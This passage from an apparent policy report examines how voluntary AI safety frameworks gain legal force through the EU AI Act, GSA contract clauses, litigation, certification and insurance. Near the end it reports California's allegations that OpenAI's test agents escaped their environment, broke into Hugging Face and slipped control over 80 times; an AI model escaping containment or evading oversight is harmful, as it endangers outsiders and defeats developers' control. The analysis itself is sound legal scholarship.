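In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other guidance. Once the Commission had confirmed that enough guidance was available, companies would have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI built into regulated products. The proposal also set December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates the rules could start.

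The EU's legislators kept those final dates but dropped the conditions. The EU published the finished law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have taken effect. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, instead of 2 August 2026
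- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, instead of 2 August 2027

ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* stresses that these dates have "no ifs or buts". Under the original proposal, late standards could have delayed the rules, until the final dates at the latest. Now the rules start on these dates even if the standards are late again, in which case companies will have to show compliance without them. Finishing the standards early also no longer brings the rules forward.

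The standards remain relevant despite the delay because the requirements they are meant to explain are still in the Act. Drafters have more time to finish, although they may have to revise anything that conflicts with the Omnibus's amendments. The delay mainly disadvantages companies that prepared for August 2026. They can still use a draft to organise their testing and records or to reassure a customer, but it doesn't give them a presumption of compliance, and their high-risk duties won't begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

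It is unclear how many companies use the drafts anyway, partly because none has to declare it before the rules apply. Companies can already get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard wasn't written for the Act and following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. Some official preparation has continued. Uuk notes that the Commission is consulting on a template for assessing how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, and has invited organisations to test it. The duty to carry out these assessments now starts in December 2027.

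National enforcement may not be ready either. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for supervising the market, even though the deadline was August 2025.

### Whether attachment to law makes the code more durable

The American documents in earlier sections needed new supporters after their sponsors left. The EU code had a legal purpose from the start, but a change in political priorities has already put it under some strain. A briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) described the code as clarifying a law from the Commission's previous term at a time when the EU had turned towards competitiveness and simplification. Several industries wanted a pause in the AI Act.

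The EU granted a delay for high-risk systems, but the duties that the code supports continued on schedule. The Omnibus even expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This is decent evidence that attaching a voluntary code to binding law helps it last, although the European policy shift was much milder than the American one. No EU leader set out to repeal the whole Act, as President Trump did when he revoked Executive Order 14110.

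EU procedure also makes rules harder to change. Trump needed only a signature to change US policy, whereas the Omnibus needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments and took about eight months. A future Commission that disliked the code could still neglect it, or enforce the Act weakly, without a vote.

When legislators postponed the high-risk rules, they also postponed the main reason to follow the harmonised standards, which shows the disadvantage of tying a framework so closely to a law. NIST's AI RMF is less exposed to any one decision because several states and many companies use it for different purposes. If the EU repealed Article 55, the code would immediately lose its legal function and survive only where others had adopted it. It could survive this way, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code's safety chapter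 may shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time, but it would still have to meet the Act's duties and would probably have to explain how its new approach compared with the code. By contrast, a company can abandon a voluntary American pledge without having to satisfy a regulator in some other way. The large developers have remained signatories, which is consistent with this incentive to stay, but it may also mean that the code has asked for little they weren't already doing.

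The Act treats the code as temporary. Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on it only until a harmonised standard is published for the same duties. The standards bodies could reuse much of the code's text, but they would be free to rewrite the demanding parts. A company that conformed to the new standard would gain a presumption of compliance, which the code doesn't offer. The record on high-risk standards suggests the replacement could take years.

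## Procurement memos and federal contract clauses

The US government can make a voluntary text legally binding without a new statute by writing it into its contracts to buy AI, whereas the EU's code of practice depends on a statute for its force. A vendor that signs such a contract must meet its terms even if the policy behind them later changes.

A purchasing memo binds only federal agencies, so its requirements bind a vendor only if the agency writes them into the contract. Suppose a memo tells agencies to require warning before a vendor changes its model, and one agency leaves that requirement out. The vendor can then change the model without warning and not breach the contract. The agency, not the vendor, answers to the White House for disobeying the memo.

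A procurement memo binds vendors only once officials turn it into contract language. Usually an agency drafts a standard clause, and a contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, includes it in the proposed terms. Vendors can decline those terms, but for any that accept, the clause is hard law, meaning it is legally binding.

### From M-24-18 to a standard clause

The Office of Management and Budget replaced M-24-18, the Biden administration's memo on buying AI, with M-25-22 in April 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, published its first draft of a standard AI clause 11 months later. Any duties that M-24-18 left on vendors are therefore in contracts that individual agencies wrote at the time, which makes those duties hard to trace.

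M-25-22 went further by directing agencies to put certain terms in their AI contracts, and GSA drafted its clause under that memo, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. Baker Botts, another law firm, also links the clause to two later documents. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". A December 2025 memo, M-26-04, covers how agencies should apply those principles.

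GSA released the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), numbered 552.239-7001. It planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. The draft would also have brought older soft law into those contracts, because vendors would have had to supply documentation consistent with NIST's AI RMF on request, along with whatever an agency needed for the impact assessments that M-25-21 requires. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework spread to contractors in a similar way earlier.

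Companies objected to much of the draft. GSA extended the comment period, published a heavily revised version on 17 June, and accepted comments on it until 3 August. It announced the final text on 28 September, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*.

The three versions differ most on these points:

| | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor sells to the government or uses in performing the contract | Language models that process government data, except those embedded in common commercial products | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
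| Government's licence | Use for "any lawful Government purpose", with no refusals based on vendor policy | Narrower, without the "any lawful" grant | No reported return of the March licence |
| "Unbiased AI" | "Commercial efforts" to follow a list of principles | Principles kept, with a stricter duty | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; no list |
| Supply chain | Main contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Duties reach developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties reach subcontractors that handle government data |

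The final clause is narrower than the March draft in one respect and broader than the June draft in another. Under the March draft, a consulting firm that used a chatbot to help write a report for an agency could have fallen under the clause. The final version no longer covers that firm. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes the clause as "self-deleting" when a contractor uses a language model only on its internal systems, meaning it has no effect there even if it appears in the contract. But a word processor with a built-in assistant, which the June draft might have exempted as a common commercial product, is now covered if the assistant is a material feature and handles government data.

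GSA changed the language on bias more than once. The March draft required vendors to keep their systems from favouring "ideological dogmas", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The June version imposed a stricter duty, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). By September GSA had cut the list of principles and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The replacement, quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), is a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty.

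Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the cut with "Hallelujah". She pointed out that GSA could cut only so much, because the executive order still applies to agencies. Her comments appear in Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

Some of the old policy remains in the revised clause. Vendors must still hand over documentation and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked.

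### The class deviation

GSA put the clause into use before holding a formal rulemaking. It issued the text as a class deviation, a change to an agency's contract rules that takes effect immediately and lasts until the agency rescinds it or adds it to its regulations. GSA issued it through a standing memo, Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, first signed the memo in January, and GSA has kept adding to it since.

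The memo instructs contracting staff to follow the deviation text instead of the corresponding published regulation. Each deviation stays in force "until rescinded or incorporated". Contracting officers could use the AI clause at once and had to include it in new contracts from 19 October 2026. They could also add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

The memo implements an executive order meant to cut procurement rules. That order requires agencies to minimise any regulation that has no basis in a statute or executive order and isn't essential to sound procurement. The AI clause was consistent with this requirement because it had a basis in Order 14319. If a later president revokes Order 14319, GSA will have a weaker case for keeping the parts of the clause that implement it, but GSA will still have to remove them.

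GSA has used the same method for other policies. According to its instructions to staff, it turned Executive Order 14398 into clause 52.222-90 through a class deviation that took effect immediately. Agencies can replace deviations just as fast. In December 2025, the Department of Commerce (2025) rescinded 14 procurement memos and replaced them with a single class deviation.

The quick route may be vulnerable to a court challenge. Baker Botts argued in the spring that GSA had given the public 14 days to comment on the policy when federal law requires 60, and that Congress had not clearly authorized the harshest terms. GSA has since taken two rounds of comments and dropped several of those terms, so both arguments are probably weaker against the final clause. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking but hasn't set dates.

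### What the clause requires

Three numbers matter most to a vendor:

- Seven calendar days. The vendor must tell the government within this time about a material change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases its bias, or makes its output worse or less truthful.
- 72 hours. This is the time limit for telling the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. The March draft also had a 72-hour deadline, but that one was for reporting security incidents.
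- 25%. If the government terminates for cause, the vendor's liability for the cost of decommissioning the system can't exceed 25% of the value of the affected order. In March GSA had proposed no cap, though it would have charged these costs only to vendors that breached the unbiased AI principles.

The seven-day rule is the part of the clause closest to what frontier safety frameworks cover, and GSA kept it in every draft. It requires vendors to give notice when they weaken a guardrail, but lets them decide whether to weaken it. A vendor that removes a filter on Monday and tells the contracting officer on Friday has complied. The clause sets no minimum level of safety. The notice goes to the customer, whereas California requires large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks.

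The government can act on the notice, however. According to Will, it may suspend its use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems. It may also run its own automated tests. Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause combines notice of a model change with access to the successor model and buyer-run tests, and recommends the same structure to private customers. The March text required vendors to make a reasonable effort to provide 30 days of overlapping access before replacing a major version and 15 days before replacing a minor one.

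The clause also overrides any conflicting company policy, terms of service or click-through agreement, according to Wiley. Before the new rule, GSA had spent about a decade accommodating standard commercial software licences, by Baker Botts' account. Now a vendor whose standard terms let it change the model without telling customers must still notify the government within seven days. Vendors can presumably still rely on terms that don't conflict with the clause.

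### How duties pass down the supply chain

Most agencies don't buy AI directly from the company that trained it. They may buy from a reseller or a software firm that builds on another company's model, so the government has no contract with the company that trained the model. A flow-down clause deals with this by requiring the main contractor to impose the same duties on its subcontractors.

Suppose a software firm sells an agency a chatbot that runs on a frontier developer's model. If the chatbot sends officials' prompts to the developer's servers, the developer is handling government data, and the software firm must put the clause in its agreement with the developer. If the firm instead downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own machines, the developer never receives the data, so it probably isn't a subcontractor under the September definition, which depends on handling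 government data. In either case, the software firm must report a material weakening of the guardrails.

The June draft would have treated these cases more alike. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the draft's duties reached the whole supply chain, including companies outside the government contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called this unworkable for developers that release open-weight models. These developers can't easily sign an agreement with everyone who downloads a model. Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely adopts that approach.

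Under one exception, contractors needn't pass down the clause's requirements on foreign origin and control for "fully open" models, whose developers have published the architecture, weights, code and data. Publishing only the weights isn't enough. The exception also covers open-source components, which the clause defines partly by reference to the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. This static reference helps define the term but doesn't require vendors to adopt the catalogue.

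Flow-down works poorly when the subcontractor is much more powerful than the contractor. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its AI through a click-through agreement it can't negotiate. The March draft would have made that company responsible for its supplier's compliance. The September clause requires "best efforts" in choosing and overseeing subcontractors, which is easier to meet, but the main contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause. If a frontier developer refuses the terms, the small company may have to find another model or give up the contract.

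A company that knowingly bills the government while hiding an important breach can lose the contract and also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 such cases across all industries in the 2025 fiscal year.

A memo can affect a vendor's liability under the False Claims Act without binding the vendor. M-26-04 describes compliance with its requirements as "material to contract eligibility and payment", which Baker Botts reads as an attempt to support future suits under the Act. That description isn't decisive, because under the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, courts look at whether the government would really have refused to pay if it had known of the breach.

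### A contract that outlasts its memo

In a hypothetical case, an agency signs a one-year contract for a chatbot on 20 November 2026, and the government can extend it for up to four more years. The order is worth $2 million, and the vendor uses a frontier developer's model under an agreement that includes the flowed-down clause. In November 2028, the Office of Management and Budget rescinds M-25-22 and M-26-04.

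The vendor's duties don't change that day, because its promise to notify the agency of weaker guardrails is in the contract, which nobody has amended. Suppose the developer loosens the model's refusals in March 2029 and the vendor learns of it. If the change is material, the vendor must notify the agency within seven days. If the vendor conceals the change and the agency terminates for cause, the vendor could owe up to $500,000 in decommissioning costs.

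These duties last as long as the contract does. If the government uses every extension, they last until November 2031, three years after the memos disappeared. The government alone decides whether to extend, so an administration that disliked the clause could let the contract expire as early as November 2029, or end it sooner under the termination rights that federal contracts normally include. The developer's duties come from its agreement with the vendor and last until the agreement ends or the two companies change it.

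The agency and the vendor can also amend the contract. GSA's rules allow contracting officers to bring later rule changes into an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning each side gives something of value. A vendor would usually be glad to drop a reporting duty, and the agency might ask for a lower price in return. The White House can tell agencies to seek such amendments, but it can't change the contract by memo. The vendor can't remove the duty by changing its terms of service either.

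Whether new contracts include the clause depends on GSA. The class deviation is a separate document from the two rescinded memos, so contracting officers would have to keep using the clause until GSA withdrew or replaced the deviation. By 2028 GSA might have put the clause into its published regulations, where removal would normally require public notice and comment. Even then, GSA could tell its staff to stop using the clause by issuing another deviation from the published rules, which is how it adopted the clause.

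Contracts on the Multiple Award Schedule are easier to change because GSA periodically sends revised terms to all contract holders. It planned to add the AI clause in an update on 6 November 2026. Under the March plan, vendors would have had 60 days to accept or lose their place on the schedule. GSA could remove the clause the same way, and few vendors would object.

Enforcement would probably weaken before the text did. A whistleblower suing over an invoice from 2029 would have to show that the breach mattered to the government's decision to pay, and the vendor would point out that the government had rescinded the memo saying it did. The agency might also have nobody left who reads the notices. The contract's reference to "unbiased AI principles" could become unclear too, because the government would no longer follow the documents that define them.

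The March draft would have tied the contract much more closely to later policy. It required vendors, on request, to carry out "to the maximum extent possible" any directives on AI systems that the budget office issued during the contract. This was a dynamic reference, meaning it included memos not yet written, so a vendor that signed in 2026 might have become subject to a new administration's memo in 2029.

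### How a contract can remove safeguards

Contract language can lower a vendor's safety standards as easily as raise them. GSA's March draft gave the government an "irrevocable" licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Because the clause overrode conflicting terms, a usage policy that banned some kinds of surveillance, for example, would have had no effect on a government customer acting lawfully.

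GSA added that vendors wouldn't have to retrain a model or alter its weights. Baker Botts concludes that the target was the layer around the model, meaning its standing instructions, its filters, and the vendor's restrictions on use. Refusals learned in training could have stayed. But developers also rely on that outer layer to manage serious risks, as OpenAI did to limit cyber misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex.

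California's SB 53 makes "discretionary" harder to define. A large developer that had promised a filter in its safety framework could argue that the law obliged it to keep the filter. The government could answer that the developer made the promise voluntarily and can revise it at any time. Both points are correct, and a court would have had to decide which one mattered.

There is a reasonable case for some version of the licence. An agency that analyses malware or terrorist propaganda needs a model that will work with such material, and officials answer to courts and Congress in a way that a vendor's employees don't. But a model can handle a lawful use badly. Baker Botts observes that many refusals exist because the developer found areas where its model couldn't answer reliably, and that the same draft required truthful answers.

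GSA dropped the broad licence in the June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This also limited the effect of the precedence rule, under which the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, because the rule threatens a vendor's usage policy only if something in the clause conflicts with that policy. If the March licence had gone into contracts, it would have been as durable as the notice duties are now. A later president could have told agencies to respect vendors' restrictions, but vendors would have had no right to insist on them until their contracts ended or the agency agreed to a change.

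### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The March draft appeared during a dispute over the same demand. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the Pentagon had given Anthropic an ultimatum to allow use of its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions. The disputed uses were autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*.

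The government did more than switch suppliers. In the same week as GSA's draft, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American company, and GSA removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule. The administration also ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued in California on 9 March and brought a separate, narrower case in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

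The Pentagon argued that it shouldn't have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. A commander can't easily plan around software that might refuse a lawful order. Anthropic argued that a vendor may set conditions on what it sells, and that the government had punished it for publicly criticising the Pentagon's demands.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case on 27 August. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the unlawful part was using powers outside the contract to punish Anthropic more widely,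 including by telling military contractors they couldn't do unrelated business with it.

A month later, the Washington court ruled the other way and upheld the supply chain risk label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) says the court accepted the Pentagon's central argument about unreliable suppliers.

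This decision didn't overturn Lin's, because the Washington court doesn't hear appeals from California's federal courts. But the two courts disagreed sharply about whether the Pentagon had a genuine security concern, and it is unclear how the government can apply the label without repeating what Lin prohibited. Anthropic was considering its next step in late September.

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept a vendor's restrictions. GSA's retreat doesn't either, since the Pentagon also negotiates its own AI contracts and can ask for "any lawful use" terms there. A developer that refuses those terms can cite a California judgment if the government retaliates, but Anthropic spent almost six months in court to get that judgment and then lost the other case.

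## Courts, customers, auditors and insurers

Negligence law applies to everyone, unlike a federal contract clause, which binds only a vendor that signs it. A voluntary standard can therefore matter in a lawsuit even if no statute cites it and the defendant never agreed to follow it. If a chatbot's advice injures someone, that person's lawyer can show the jury NIST's AI RMF and ask why the developer did less.

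### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

A plaintiff in a negligence case must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Jurors usually can't judge technical precautions unaided, so each side calls experts, who often rely on standards. The plaintiff's expert cites a standard to show what a competent company would have done, and the defendant's expert may cite the same standard to show that the defendant met it.

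The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Tugboats without radio receivers had missed warnings of an approaching storm. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, so the owners could argue that going without one was normal. Judge Learned Hand held them negligent anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Under this rule, an industry's custom is relevant to whether a company was careful, but it isn't conclusive.

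Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, find that courts treat formal standards in much the same way. In the decisions they surveyed, following a standard was almost never conclusive, and departing from one was rarely enough to establish liability. Their sample is fairly small and covers only reported decisions, so it misses most cases that settled early. They also used ChatGPT to research and draft the article, which is a reason to check its citations. But their main finding is what one would expect from *The T.J. Hooper*.

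AI frameworks may carry less weight than older standards. Hurwitz and Lu argue that custom persuades courts because it represents accumulated experience, and a new technology has little of that. Corporate Compliance Insights points out that defendants can also argue that no settled standard existed when they acted. The AI RMF is further weakened as a defence because a plaintiff could still argue that a developer that followed it chose an unreasonable risk tolerance.

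A standard's publication date also affects how it can be used as evidence. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), a Mississippi court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 couldn't by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let an expert use a later standard for a different purpose, to show that a more stable design had been feasible.

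Courtroom evidence is an unusually durable form of soft law residue because it concerns what people knew and could do at the time. Suppose a jury has to judge a release from August 2024. NIST had published its Generative AI Profile the month before, and the profile would still be evidence of known risks even if NIST withdrew it in 2027. The developer could argue that the withdrawal showed how little experts had agreed, but could hardly claim that nobody had described the risk. Hurwitz and Lu think even executive orders can influence what juries expect in this way, although the orders create no duties that private plaintiffs can enforce.

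The standard also has to fit the defendant. In one case that Hurwitz and Lu describe, a court stopped an expert from judging a manufacturer by workplace safety rules written for employers, but accepted the same expert's analysis under a mechanical engineering standard. AI companies will probably have similar disputes, because one company may train a model, another may build a product on it, and a third may offer that product to the public.

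### Defective products and punitive damages

Under strict product liability, even a careful company can be liable for a defective product. Most states still let juries hear about industry standards when they decide whether a product was defective. A minority, including Pennsylvania, exclude evidence of compliance because they think it concerns the company's conduct rather than the product.

Fryc suggests that following widely adopted standards such as NIST's can be "dispositive" in most strict liability cases. That seems too strong, because courts in Hurwitz and Lu's survey rarely treated compliance as decisive. The claim fits the AI RMF especially poorly, since the framework covers an organisation's procedures rather than its product. Courts also haven't settled whether an AI system that runs in the cloud and changes every few weeks is a product.

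Standards also matter for punitive damages, which juries award to punish especially bad conduct. Following a standard helps the defendant because it suggests good faith. The usual example of this defence's limits is *General Motors Corp. v. Moseley* (Blackburn, 1994). In October 1989, another pickup truck struck the driver's side of Shannon Moseley's GMC pickup. The fuel tank, which sat on the side of the truck, ruptured and caught fire, and Moseley died.

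In a 1993 case against General Motors, a Georgia jury awarded about $105 million, including $101 million in punitive damages. According to *Moseley v. General Motors Corp. and Ruprecht*, an account by the plaintiff-side law firm Butler Prather, the evidence showed that the company had known about the defect for more than a decade. An appeals court overturned the verdict, which makes the case a weaker example, but it also held that compliance with safety regulations doesn't rule out punitive damages if there is "other evidence showing culpable behavior". Following a voluntary framework is unlikely to offer more protection than complying with those binding federal rules.

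Fryc lists two more cases in which companies followed industry standards and still faced punitive damages. One company knew of a remaining risk and neither warned people nor fixed it, and the other knowingly endangered people. This should worry an AI developer that follows the AI RMF conscientiously, because the framework has organisations record the risks they find and decide which to accept. These records help to show good faith if the decisions were sensible, but otherwise they show that the company knew about the risks it accepted.

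### Rulings and allegations in AI cases

Fryc also writes that courts are already using frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care. The rulings Fryc cites for the general principle involve a school district and a cruise line, and none applies the AI RMF to an AI company. The only AI case Fryc cites is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful death suit over a minor's relationship with a companion chatbot. Fryc cites it for the theory that a chatbot can be a defective product.

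In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* let the main claims proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling was important, but it wasn't about standards. By January 2026 the parties had reportedly agreed to settle, which removed one of the best chances for a higher court to decide how negligence and product liability apply to chatbots.

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, a voluntary standard that sorts driving automation into levels, to show that its system required a driver's full attention. The plaintiffs tried to exclude the standard, but the judge admitted it. In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. We can't tell from the verdict how jurors weighed the standard, but it didn't keep Tesla from being held liable.

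Most of the suits against OpenAI are still at the allegation stage. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarises one over the death of a user named Shamblin, in which the plaintiffs point to effective guardrails "deployed elsewhere". This is the radio argument from *The T.J. Hooper*, and it doesn't need a published standard, because a plaintiff can cite any precaution another company has already adopted, including a voluntary one.

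Plaintiffs are also using OpenAI's own words. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed for a man who blames ChatGPT for a medical emergency, quotes the company's statement that its health product would "support, not replace, medical care". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for "negligent undertaking". Under that doctrine, someone who voluntarily takes on the job of protecting others must do it with reasonable care.

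This claim is the most direct way to turn a voluntary commitment into a legal duty, but it is hard to win. Hurwitz and Lu explain that courts typically ask whether the injured person relied on the commitment or whether it increased the risk. A parent who let a teenager use a chatbot because of its advertised safety features might show reliance, but somebody who had never heard of the developer's safety framework couldn't show that they relied on it.

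If a company breaks its own policy, that can be evidence of negligence even without a separate duty, especially if breaking it made harm more likely. Courts treat internal policies as relevant but not decisive, since otherwise the company with the strictest rules would face the most liability.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

Under consumer protection law, the state has to prove only that a company misled people about a precaution, not that the precaution was reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission's general test treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. State laws are broadly similar. As under SB 53's ban on false statements, a company can usually drop a safety commitment openly, but it risks liability if it stops keeping the promise and leaves it on its website.

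The commission has brought AI cases under this law, including those against DoNotPay and Air AI cited in BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). But those cases concerned unsupported claims about AI products, and neither company was a frontier developer. The states have gone further. The attorneys general of Florida, Texas and California sued OpenAI under general consumer or unfair competition laws within six months in 2026.

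Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy, including to the parents of teenagers, while knowing it was dangerous. It quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which OpenAI could reasonably argue is too vague to mislead anybody. But a claim that a product is safe for teenagers is easier to test against the facts.

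California's suit is much closer to the subject of frontier safety frameworks. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November, as Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports. It concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face, which SB 53's incident-reporting rules had failed to cover. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that:

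- OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight.
- It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, and broke its own internal policies.
- It missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It later admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

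These are the state's allegations, and it makes many of them "on information and belief", meaning it thinks they are true but hasn't yet proved them. If it can prove them, it has a strong case for deception, because "constant oversight" is a factual claim about what the company was doing.

The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although the unfair competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes. Bonta's choice resembles that of Texas, which used its consumer law instead of its AI act. His approach also means that a developer's safety promises can have legal consequences in states without a frontier AI law.

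Companies can reduce this risk by wording their promises carefully. Anthropic (2026) says its public account of its voluntary commitments covers how it is "meeting and working towards" them. A plaintiff would find it hard to prove that statement false, since a company can be working towards a commitment it hasn't met.

### What investors can claim

Investors can sue if a company misleads them about something important to the value of its shares. The rules are strictest for the documents a company files when it first sells shares to the public, where it can be liable for a material misstatement even if the misstatement was unintentional. This hardly affected the leading AI start-ups, which were private, until Anthropic filed for its November 2026 share offering.

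The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that a company that plainly describes catastrophic risks in such a filing gives its opponents a document to quote, while one that plays them down may mislead investors. The first soon happened to Anthropic. It amended its filing on 10 November with a warning about the scale of harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and nonprofits suing the company quoted the warning two days later.

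No investor appears to have sued a frontier developer over a broken safety promise yet. Such a plaintiff would generally have to show a loss, but a company that skips a safety test to release a model sooner may see its share price rise. The claim becomes much more realistic after an accident, when the price falls and lawyers compare the company's statements with its conduct.

### Questionnaires and certificates

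Business customers can ask about safety before anything goes wrong. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI tool that summarises patient records. It sends the vendor a questionnaire, which might ask whether the vendor follows the AI RMF or holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The vendor answers yes, and the hospital's lawyers attach the answers to the contract as a warranty, meaning the vendor promises that they are true. As with a government contract, that promise binds the vendor even if NIST later rewrites or withdraws the framework.

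A certificate means the hospital doesn't have to check each answer. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system rather than the model, so the auditor doesn't have to try to break the model's safeguards or measure whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

A certificate covers only the activities that an organisation chooses to include in its management system, so a developer could include the service it sells to businesses and leave out the research group that trains new models. The hospital might not mind, since it is buying the service, but somebody worried about an escape from a test environment would want to know about the research group.

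Hurwitz and Lu expect that lawsuits over ISO/IEC 42001 will depend on documents, audit trails and expert interpretation, and will resemble corporate governance disputes more than product disputes. False claims of compliance are riskier. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court allowed expert evidence that a company had advertised compliance with technical standards without testing for it, finding the evidence relevant to both negligence and breach of warranty. An AI vendor that claims compliance on a questionnaire without checking could face the same argument.

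These purchasing terms mainly affect business use. A customer cares about its own data, reliable output and having someone to hold responsible when the tool fails. It has little reason to negotiate over the next model's training.

### What insurers can require

Insurers can impose safety standards on companies that no regulator supervises. An insurer might exclude AI losses from a general policy, charge more to cover them, or cover them only if the company follows a named standard. It could also ask about safety practices in the application and refuse a claim if the answers were false. Hurwitz and Lu note that insurers in older industries helped turn good practice into accepted standards, but find that AI still has no mature system of insurers and certifiers.

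Part of the problem is that insurers set prices from past losses, and the most serious AI risks have no such record. Potential losses may also be too large to insure. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's filing, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs have an interest in making the warning sound alarming, but so does a company that wants to protect itself against later claims by investors.

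If Anthropic is right, insurers will have the least influence where the potential harm is greatest. An insurer can require a retailer to have a person check its chatbot's refund decisions in exchange for cover, because it can estimate what wrong refunds would cost. It can't influence how a developer trains a frontier model in the same way if it won't insure the worst outcome at any price. It could still set conditions on cover for smaller incidents during testing, such as a break-in at another company.

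### Pressure on training and testing

Courts can examine more of a developer's work than most customers or insurers can. Developers may already be liable for physical harm or property damage if they were negligent in developing, storing or releasing a model, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. Negligence law requires an injury, so a reckless test that harms nobody leads to no claim. For years, liability therefore mattered mainly after release, but the Hugging Face break-in showed that an unreleased model can harm an outsider.

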